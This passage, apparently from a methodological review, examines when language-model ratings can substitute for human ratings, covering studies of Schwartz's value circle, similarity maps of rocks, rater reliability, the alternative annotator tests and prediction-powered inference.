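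Such errors can change a study's conclusions. People's arousal ratings had almost no relation to the age at which children learn a word (−0.03). Children appeared to learn more arousing words earlier when GPT-4o rated arousal (−0.25) and later when GPT-4o-mini did (0.25).

### Schwartz's circle of values

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, serve compatible aims, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The standard questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value, and respondents rate how much each person is like them from 1 to 6.

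Researchers produce the circle by applying MDS to correlations between answers across respondents, not to similarity ratings. Values that the same people tend to hold therefore lie close together on the map. Values on opposite sides of the circle correlate negatively, meaning that people who care more than average about one tend to care less than average about the other.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They ran each of five prompts 300 times at each of two temperatures, and treated each run as one respondent. They then made two-dimensional maps of the correlations between the 19 values and used Procrustes alignment to compare each map with one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The table shows the range of misfit across models and temperatures. A misfit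 of 0 is a perfect match.

| Prompt | Misfit |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire instructions only | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| A short persona written by the model | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| A person who holds a particular value | 0.10 to 0.23 |

With the plain instructions, GPT-4's maps of the 19 values had misfits of 0.92 and 0.88, about as poor as chance, since two unrelated maps would have a misfit of roughly 0.92, assuming the usual scaling. With those instructions, the models' answers either hardly varied between runs or were inconsistent across questions about the same value. Names and demographic details worked well for some models, such as Gemma 2, and badly for others. Only the "value anchor" prompt, which named a value, reliably produced a circle like the human one.

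The prompt affected the average answers much less. Many combinations of model and prompt ranked the 19 values in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations above 0.8. A model can therefore match people's ranking of the values even if it fails to capture how the values relate to one another.

### Why naming a value produces a circle

A value anchor was an instruction to answer as a person devoted to, for example, obeying all rules and laws. The anchor phrases came from a different questionnaire than the one the model answered, so they didn't repeat its items. The model gave the named value the highest score, its neighbours on the circle of values somewhat lower scores, and the values on the opposite side the lowest. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the average scores followed a curve close to a sine wave.

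This pattern is enough to produce the circle. Suppose each value i has an angle θ_i on the circle, and naming a value at angle a gives value i a score of cos(θ_i − a). If the named values are evenly spaced, the correlation between any two values across runs is exactly

r_ij = cos(θ_i − θ_j)

With 19 values, neighbouring values correlate at 0.95 and opposite values at almost −1, so MDS recovers the circle. The researchers create the differences between respondents by naming a different value each time. The model then infers which other values such a person would hold, and its answers appear to match the human pattern. But a good fit doesn't show that the model would produce the same mix of people as a real population, or correlations of the right strength.

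### The circle in the wording of the questions

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, looked for the circle without asking a model any questions. They turned the 57 descriptions into embeddings and correlated these instead of people's answers. At first they found almost no negative correlations, because the descriptions share so much wording and style that their embeddings are all similar.

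They solved this by subtracting the average of all 57 embeddings from each one. Suppose two embeddings are (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the 10 represents shared style. The angle between them is small, so their cosine similarity, which is closely related to correlation, is 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The straight-line distance between them stays 2, so the subtraction matters only for measures that depend on angles.

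Some negative correlations were inevitable, because the embeddings add up to zero after the subtraction and can't all point the same way. The pattern of which values correlated negatively is stronger evidence. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations from the best embedding model agreed with the human ones at 0.74. After Procrustes alignment, the two axes of the embedding map matched the human axes at 0.88 and 0.82, far above the chance level of about 0.27 for 19 items.

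### Judging values and holding them

Embeddings reflect what the descriptions of values mean, while the circle of values found in human data reflects which values the same people hold. For example, keeping up family customs and living in a safe country are different ideas, but people who care about one may often care about the other. A model asked how alike these two values are could reasonably give a low rating, while a model answering as a series of different people should give them high or low scores together.

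Neither Rozen and colleagues nor Pellert and colleagues asked a model to rate the similarity of two values. The right benchmark for such ratings would be a human panel's similarity ratings of the same values. A map based on the model's ratings wouldn't necessarily be wrong if it differed from Schwartz's circle.

The meanings of the values may still explain much of the circle in models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares the internal directions a model uses to express values by default with those it uses when prompted to express them. The part they shared formed a circle like Schwartz's, but the differences between them did not. The circle therefore doesn't seem to depend on the model playing a role.

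*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested models without giving them a person to imitate. Thirty-five people and 12 models ranked the same 140 moral statements by priority, with each model repeating the ranking ten times at each of two temperatures. The maps from the models' rankings matched the human map poorly, with correlations of at most 0.37 after Procrustes alignment. Two Qwen models gave such uniform rankings that the researchers couldn't make maps from them.

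The human map came from three distinct viewpoints among the participants, but each model's map came from differences between repeated runs, which are mostly noise. The poor match is therefore weak evidence about whether the models capture how values relate to one another.

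## Deciding when model ratings can replace human ratings

Model ratings can be good enough for one purpose and misleading for another, so researchers should state their purpose before testing the ratings.

| Use | What the ratings must get right | What to check against people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing stimuli | roughly which pairs are alike | correlation with panel averages on a sample of pairs |
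| Building a space for a cognitive model | the axes and their relative lengths | each axis on held-out items, then behaviour |
| Scoring an AI system | distances, with errors unrelated to the system's own | the system's agreement with people on a sample of pairs |
| Describing a population | averages and differences between people | ratings from that population, some of them repeated |

Scoring an AI system against a surrogate's ratings is risky because the system can agree well with the surrogate but poorly with people. If a surrogate's ratings correlate with people's at 0.80, and an image network's distances correlate with the surrogate's ratings at 0.80, the network's correlation with people could still be anywhere from 0.28 to 1.00. (For correlations a and b, the limits are ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].) It will be near the bottom of that range if the network and the surrogate make the same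 mistakes, which is plausible when both learned from similar data.

### Which items people should rate

The best sample for a map is a random subset of the items, with people rating every pair in it. Sixty of the 360 rocks form 1,770 pairs. With ten raters per pair, the subset takes 17,700 ratings and the whole set would take 646,200. At the workload and pay in Izydorczyk and Bröder's study, and before exclusions, the subset needs about 112 people and £280, compared with 4,090 people and £10,225 for the whole set.

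Researchers could instead draw 1,770 pairs at random from all 360 rocks. That would give a good estimate of the overall correlation, but an eight-axis map of 360 rocks has 2,880 coordinates, which is more than the number of pairs, while a map of 60 rocks has only 480.

Researchers have to choose the subset at random because clear, typical examples would make the model look better than it is. Even in a random subset, only about 54 of the 1,770 pairs will be two rocks of the same kind. If the use depends on telling one piece of granite from another, researchers should add more of those pairs.

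Researchers can also use the human map of the subset to help build the final map. Dickson and colleagues describe a two-step method that Sanders and Nosofsky proposed for large sets, in which researchers map a representative subset from people's ratings and then train a network to place the other items on that map. With a surrogate, researchers could place the other items without training a network. They would map all 360 rocks from the surrogate's ratings, align that map with the human map of 60, and take the positions of the other 300 from the aligned map.

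### How many raters

Turned around, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R, where ρ is the reliability of a single rating:

k = R(1 − ρ)/[ρ(1 − R)]

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of ten raters has a reliability of 0.81, and the average of 21 raters reaches 0.90. The last column of the table shows how many items researchers could cover if they allocated the same 17,700 ratings differently.

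| Ratings per pair | Reliability of the average | Noise ceiling | Items covered by 17,700 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 188 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 109 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 84 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 42 |

The number of raters needed per pair depends heavily on the items. Izydorczyk and Bröder's published reliabilities imply that a single rating has a reliability of about 0.50 for mammals, 0.34 for foods and 0.21 for countries. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 4 raters per pair for mammals, 8 for foods and 16 for countries. A small pilot with three or four ratings for each of 100 pairs gives a rough estimate of the single-rating reliability, ρ, for a new set of items.

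The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make unrelated errors. If they all misread the instructions in the same way, reliability will be high even though the ratings are wrong. A wide gap between categories also raises reliability, so researchers who care about differences within categories should estimate reliability separately for pairs from the same category.

### What a correlation is worth

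There is no standard cut-off for a good enough correlation, but researchers can convert one into a number of raters. They first divide the model's correlation with the panel by the noise ceiling, which estimates its correlation with the true average, r. The model is then as accurate as a panel of

k = r²(1 − ρ)/[ρ(1 − r²)]

people. With ten raters per pair and ρ = 0.30, a model that correlates with the panel at 0.80 is worth about nine raters. At 0.60, it is worth about two.

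This number is useful for comparing costs, but a model "worth nine people" makes different errors from nine people. The people's errors are mostly noise scattered over all the pairs, while the model's may all concern grain size.

Researchers therefore need to compare the axes too, using rocks that played no part in the alignment. With 60 rocks, they can fit the rotation and scales on 50, predict the positions of the other ten, and do this six times so that each rock is left out once. If they instead fitted and scored a regression on the same 60 rocks, eight axes would give a correlation of about 0.37 by chance. With 60 rocks, an axis correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.88, so a researcher who needs to know whether it exceeds 0.75 needs a larger subset.

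If the map is meant to predict behaviour, researchers should finally test it on behaviour that wasn't used to build it, for example by using it with the generalized context model to predict category choices. They should run the same test on the human map of the subset, because if both maps predict poorly, that suggests a problem with the task or the cognitive model rather than the surrogate.

### The alternative annotator test

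Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to test whether a model would do better than one more person, which a correlation doesn't show. The test leaves out one panel member at a time and compares how closely the model and that person match the remaining members. For numerical ratings, a closer match means a smaller root mean squared difference from the remaining members' ratings.

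Suppose three people rate the similarity of a pair of rocks 3, 5 and 7, and the model rates it 5. If we leave out the first person, the remaining ratings are 5 and 7. The model's root-mean-square difference from them is 1.41 and the first person's is 3.16, so the model wins. If we leave out the second person, the model ties because both gave a 5. If we leave out the third, the model wins again.

Over all the pairs, p_model is the share on which the model was at least as close as the left-out person, and p_person is the share on which the person was at least as close as the model. Ties count for both. The test tries to reject the hypothesis that

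p_model ≤ p_person − ε

The margin ε allows for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the panel consists of experts, 0.15 for trained workers or students and 0.1 for crowd workers. For each pair, let d be 1 if only the person did at least as well, −1 if only the model did, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic for n pairs is

t = (d̄ − ε)/(s/√n)

where d̄ is the mean of d and s is its standard deviation. After a correction for testing several people, the model passes if it beats at least half of the panel. The method needs three or more raters and usually 50 to 100 items, though a margin of 0.1 tends to require 100 to 150.

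The margin, ε, can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 pairs the model alone is closer 42 times, the person alone is closer 38 times, and they tie 20 times. With ε = 0.1, the p-value is 0.06 and the model fails against this person. With ε = 0.2, the p-value is below 0.005 and the model wins. Researchers should therefore choose the margin and explain their choice before they see the ratings.

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the panel's mean rating gets a perfect score on this measure. The measure therefore suits a researcher who wants averages, but a model can pass even if its answers show none of the variation among human raters.

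Passing the test also doesn't show that a model has a particular axis. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 around the true average, and ignoring grain size puts the model's ratings 0.5 away from it. In a large panel, the left-out person would be further from the average than the model on about 74% of pairs. The model would pass easily without a grain-size axis, because the test compares its errors with the noise in one person's ratings.

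Skewed ratings can also help a weak model pass the test. In one of the test's ten datasets, people rated the consistency of summaries and gave 89% of them a 5. The language model Mistral passed on consistency because it gave a similar share of 5s, although its ratings across all aspects of the summaries correlated with people's at only 0.12. Similarity ratings are often skewed too, as they were for Izydorczyk and Bröder's foods, so a model that rated almost every pair near 0 might do well. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to rare answers and testing each aspect separately. On pictures of skin lesions, for instance, all the models they tested passed on aspects of colour but did poorly on aspects of shape.

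### Panels whose members rate different pairs

The test suits panels in which everyone rates the same items, but similarity studies usually give each person a small share of the pairs. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a version for this situation. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human ratings for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's. It then compares agreement within the mixed panel, R_m, with agreement within the human one, R_h, using Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples,

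R_m − R_h + 0.1(1 − R_h) > 0

If people agree at 0.30, for example, the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.23.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best method after seeing the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method.

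One dataset had correct answers to check the verdicts against. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The margin grows as people agree less, so a model that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Single ratings of rock pairs, with a reliability of about 0.25, barely qualify. A model that follows the majority can also pass while misrepresenting a smaller group, so researchers who care about both groups should test each separately.

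Both tests treat items as independent, but pairs that share a rock are not. A mistake about one rock affects 59 of the 1,770 pairs in the subset, so the tests would overstate how much evidence there is. One solution is to divide the 360 rocks at random into 180 pairs. Ten people could each rate all 180 pairs in under 20 minutes, for about £28 in total, and their ratings would be enough for either test. These pairs alone can't produce a map, so the subset would still be needed.

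### Correcting model ratings with human ones

Researchers don't have to choose between accepting a model's ratings and discarding them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of human data to measure a model's average error and subtract that error from an estimate based on many model predictions. For a mean, the estimate is

θ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃) − (1/n) Σ [f(x) − y]

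The first sum covers the N items that only the model has rated, and the second covers the n items that people have rated too. The model's rating is f and the human one is y. The 95% confidence interval is

θ ± 1.96 √(σ²_(f−y)/n + σ²_f/N)

where σ²_(f−y) is the variance of the model's errors and σ²_f is the variance of its ratings.

Suppose researchers want the average similarity of all pairs of rocks. Ten people rate each of 500 random pairs, and a model rates all 64,620. On the 500 pairs, the model's ratings are 0.8 too low on average. Its average for the other pairs is 3.0, so the corrected estimate is 3.8. If the standard deviation is 2.0 for the panel's average ratings, 1.5 for the model's ratings and 1.2 for the model's errors, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.11. The human ratings alone would give ±0.18, and the panel would have to rate about 1,370 pairs to reach ±0.11 without the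 model.

The correlation between model and human ratings in this example is 0.80. If it were 0.30, the model's errors would vary more than the human ratings do, and the combined estimate would be less precise than one from the human ratings alone. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying the model's contribution by a number λ, chosen to minimize the variance of the combined estimate. If people have rated n items and the model has rated far more, the combined estimate is then as precise as one from n/(1 − r²) human-rated items, where r is the correlation. That is 2.8n items at r = 0.80 but only 1.1n at r = 0.30.

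Noise in the human ratings also limits the gain. With one person's rating per pair of rocks, even a perfect surrogate would increase the effective sample size by only a third.

The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, but it does assume that the human-rated items are a random sample from the same population as the others, that the observations are independent, and that the model has not learned from the human data. Rewording a prompt after comparing the model's ratings with the panel's violates the last assumption, so the correction then requires new human ratings. Pairs that share a rock are not independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

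Prediction-powered inference can't validate an MDS axis either. Its main theory covers quantities such as means, medians and regression coefficients, which solve convex optimization problems, where any local minimum is also a global one. MDS coordinates don't qualify, because the search for them can stop at a local minimum and rotating the map leaves its distances unchanged. The method also corrects an average but leaves errors on individual pairs in place. In the example, adding 0.8 to every rating would keep the pairs in the same order, so nonmetric MDS would produce the same map.

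Researchers could still use the method to answer a closely related question, which is how much grain size matters when people judge the similarity of two rocks. If they have direct ratings of lightness and grain size, they can use regression to predict similarity from how much the rocks differ in each. The corrected coefficient for grain size, with its confidence interval, would show how much it matters to people, even if the model's ratings contain errors.

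### Does agreement justify substitution?

Many studies show that a model agrees with people in one setting, then use its output without correction in a related one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that this approach can't support firm conclusions about human behaviour, even when the agreement is close. Small errors can seriously distort results if they correlate with what the researcher is studying. In a simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

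The same could happen with similarity ratings. Suppose people see igneous rocks as being as similar to one another as metamorphic rocks are, but a model overrates the igneous pairs by 0.3 points and underrates the metamorphic pairs by 0.3. The model's average error is 0 and its correlation with people's ratings may be high, yet its ratings differ between the two groups by 0.6 points when people's don't differ at all.

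Hullman and colleagues set out two conditions for using model answers in place of human ones without correction. The model must not have trained on the material, and its errors must not change the quantity of interest. Researchers can rarely confirm the first condition for commercial models. The rock pictures and people's ratings of them, for instance, are available online, so a model may have trained on them. The second condition is even harder to confirm, because doing so requires already knowing the human answer.

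If researchers define the full set of items in advance and randomly choose which ones people will rate, the measured accuracy applies to the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of it. Accuracy on the 60 rocks can therefore support a claim about all 360 rocks, but not about minerals or fossils.

Hullman and colleagues favour statistical corrections such as prediction-powered inference when researchers need firm conclusions, though they report modest gains so far. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 model answers to 10,000 human ones helped no more than adding 1,275 human answers would have. They also concede that a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's bias may not need the model.

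Other researchers accept a correlation with average human ratings as enough for preliminary work. Bonifácio, Cabral-Carvalho and Cravo (2026), in *Self-report measures of subjective time*, used text embeddings to measure the overlap among 30 questionnaires about the experience of time, and checked that the similarities correlated with human judgments. They defend the method as a "first-pass mapping tool" whose results still need expert interpretation. Reading all 30 questionnaires closely would take much longer, and an expert can correct a mistaken grouping.

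That standard is reasonable when people will test the result anyway. If a model suggests ten pairs of similar rocks and people find two of them dissimilar, the researcher has lost little. Omissions are harder to notice. A model that gives too little weight to hue will rarely suggest stimuli that differ mainly in hue, so the experiment can't reveal that hue matters. Including some randomly chosen items would guard against this.

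Models are also least dependable for small effects, which are common in psychology. Hullman and colleagues describe a large comparison in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in published experiments, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Researchers who used such a model to screen ideas would let through many that fail.

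### When the raters are experts

Replacing expert raters would save money, but a replacement is hard to test because experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed an estimated 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better. Keeping only revised judgments that the researchers felt strongly about raised this to 68%, and keeping only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart raised it to 77%.

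The final test has only 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about 10 points. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, which is clearly below the human estimate but barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure is an estimate. Baig and colleagues drew one expert's score at random for each proposal and compared the two scores, even if they came from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of 92 pairs in which the same additional expert had scored both proposals. The filtering also left the test with unusually clear cases, so both experts and models would probably do worse on ordinary pairs.

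Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. In a similarity map, this may amount to overweighting one axis, which an overall score of 60% would not reveal.

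### When to check again

A successful test applies only to the model, prompt and kind of item tested. In Omar and colleagues' experiments, every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness. Including example answers in the prompt helped some models and hurt others. Researchers who want to replace human raters with a model in several domains need human ratings from each domain, and Calderon and colleagues recommend correcting for the total number of comparisons across all domains.

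When only the model or the prompt changes, researchers may not need new human ratings. They can keep the 60 rocks and their human ratings as a reference set, collect ratings of the 1,770 pairs with the new model or prompt, and repeat the comparison of axes. They should record the exact model version. They should also keep the human ratings private so that later models aren't trained on them. If they use the set to choose among many prompts, they can set aside 20 of the rocks and test the chosen prompt on them once, to see how much of the improvement carries over to rocks that weren't used to choose it.
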